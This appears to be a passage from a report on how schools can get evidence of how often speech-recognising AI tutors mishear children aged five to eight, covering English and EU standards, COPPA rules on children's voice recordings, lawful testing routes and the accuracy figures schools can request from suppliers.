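The standards cover generative AI, so a tutor that combines an ordinary recogniser with prewritten replies may fall outside them. What they mean in practice is also still unsettled. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples of products and conversations, which the university and the department will use to illustrate the standards.

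Equality law gives English schools another reason to ask for evidence. Schools must consider how their decisions affect disabled pupils and pupils of different races, which is relevant if a tutor works poorly for children who stammer or have a particular accent. These duties don't cover pupils' age, so they are little help if the tutor understands five-year-olds less well than eight-year-olds.

### American rules on children's recordings

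The main US federal rule on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, or COPPA. It applies to commercial online services for children under 13, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of its latest amendments. The rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, treats any audio or video file containing a child's voice or image as personal information. A company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting such a file, but the rule does not require the company to interpret the recording correctly.

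An exception lets a company record a child's voice without parental consent to respond to a specific request from the child. The company must delete the recording immediately after responding, and it can't share the recording, use it for anything else or collect other personal information with it. A child who asks "What's this word?" is clearly making a request, but a child who says "thirteen" is answering the tutor's question, so the exception may not cover that recording. Even when the exception applies, the company can't keep the recording to check whether its tutor misheard.

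Even with consent, a company may keep recordings only as long as reasonably needed for the purpose it collected them for, and parents can have them deleted at any time. The company also can't require children to provide more information than an activity reasonably needs, so it can't make recordings for a test collection a condition of using the tutor.

Other American requirements may concern accuracy less directly. Federal consumer law prohibits deceptive advertising, so a company that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it. A state that mandates a reading assessment, as New Mexico did with Amira, can demand proof that the scores are reliable. Schools can then ask their state education department what the company supplied. Ratings such as Evidence for ESSA's concern how much children learn, so a good rating doesn't show that a tutor recognises children's speech well.

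### Lawful ways to test

The simplest lawful route is to recruit children for a test and ask their parents for consent. The consent form should cover the recording, who will hear it and when the tester will delete it. If the tester wants to reuse the recordings after each update, the form should cover that too.

Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, lets a school consent for parents when a company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. Building a test collection for the company's later products probably goes beyond that, so a school's permission may not be enough. This older guidance still applies because the commission dropped a proposal to write school authorisation into the COPPA rule. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that the commission did so because the Department of Education was planning related changes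 to its own privacy regulations.

Sharing recordings can require a second consent from parents. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here for Now* (2025) notes that the commission doesn't consider disclosing children's data to train AI "integral" to a service, so parents must be able to refuse it and still let their child use the product. Testing may be easier to arrange, because under COPPA's definitions a contractor that uses the data only to help a company analyse how its service functions isn't a third party. A company could probably hire an outside tester without the second consent, but a laboratory that wanted to use the same recordings to compare several companies' tutors would probably need it.

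Controlled-access collections avoid the need to record new children. The holder lends existing recordings to approved users under an agreement that limits how they may use them. The original consent has to allow this, and the recordings may not match the tutor's age group, questions or microphone.

A trusted third party can instead keep the recordings, run each company's software on them and return only the scores. DrivenData did something similar in the Pasketti competition, where it withheld some of its audio from the more than 800 participants because it was too sensitive to share, then later used that audio to train the models it released. Many non-profits fall outside COPPA, so they are well suited to this role in the United States, though they would still need ethical approval and, in most cases, consent.

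Comparing groups is harder for European testers because EU law treats a child's ethnicity or speech disorder as especially sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for using data to detect bias in some cases. This should help testers check, for example, whether a tutor rejects more correct answers from children who stammer.

In England, the Department for Education expects suppliers to get permission before storing pupils' work for product improvement. For children, that permission comes from a parent or guardian. A supplier that wants to meet both this standard and the one on realistic testing will usually have to ask parents for permission.

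### What companies publish

Companies publish much more about learning and privacy than about mishearing. Third Space Learning sells Skye, a spoken maths tutor for pupils from Year 3 upwards, so only its youngest users are aged five to eight. The company's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* gives schools thirteen questions to ask any supplier and answers each for Skye. None of the questions is about how often a tool mishears a child. The answer on design and testing says that teachers check lessons and the company releases features gradually, but it gives no error rate.

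The company reports that pupils went from 34% correct at the start of a session to 92% at the end. It rightly describes this as learning within a session, not long-term attainment. It also cites up to five months' progress from one-to-one tuition and a gain of 0.37 standard deviations from tutoring, but these figures are for tutoring in general.

Third Space Learning records every session and keeps the recordings until the end of the third academic year after a pupil's last session. It says it keeps them for quality and safeguarding, and it rules out using pupils' data to train AI. With suitable permission, a sample of these recordings could show how often Skye mishears seven- and eight-year-olds.

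Material from reading software companies has similar gaps. The useful figures for SoapBox Labs' software come from an independent study by Petscher and colleagues. Ello publishes response times, and the studies of Amira measure reading gains, not how often it wrongly corrects children.

DrivenData discloses the most, publishing model cards and error rates by age, but it develops recognisers rather than tutors. Schools can't tell from these disclosures how often a tutor built on the models would give wrong feedback, because that also depends on the rest of the tutor.

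### Figures to request

A school can ask for the figures below before it buys. Each error rate should come with the number of children tested, the margin of error and the version of the software.

| Figure | Closest rule | Compulsory in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-feedback rate at ages five, six, seven and eight | EU accuracy declaration for high-risk systems | No. Some accuracy figure from December 2027, not necessarily this one |
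| Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted, for each type of task | The same EU declaration | No |
| Turns missed, and turns the child had to repeat | None specific | No |
| These rates in working classrooms, on the school's own type of device | English standard on realistic testing | No |
| These rates by dialect, home language and speech disorder | EU information on specific groups, English standard on diverse testing | No. From December 2027 for high-risk systems, "when appropriate" |
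| Change in these rates since the last update | English standard on testing new versions | No |
| How long the company keeps recordings | COPPA's published retention policy | Yes, for companies that COPPA covers |

If a supplier has only an overall word error rate, the school can ask which children it was measured on and whether they were reading, talking or giving one-word answers. A supplier with no figures for five-year-olds could still agree to a silent run.

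England's Department for Education expects suppliers to provide enough evidence that a product does what they claim, and schools there can cite this. Schools anywhere can write the figures into the contract, including a limit on wrong feedback at each age and a right to cancel if an update breaks that limit. Without such a contract, of the numbers in the table, a company must publish only how long it keeps the recordings.
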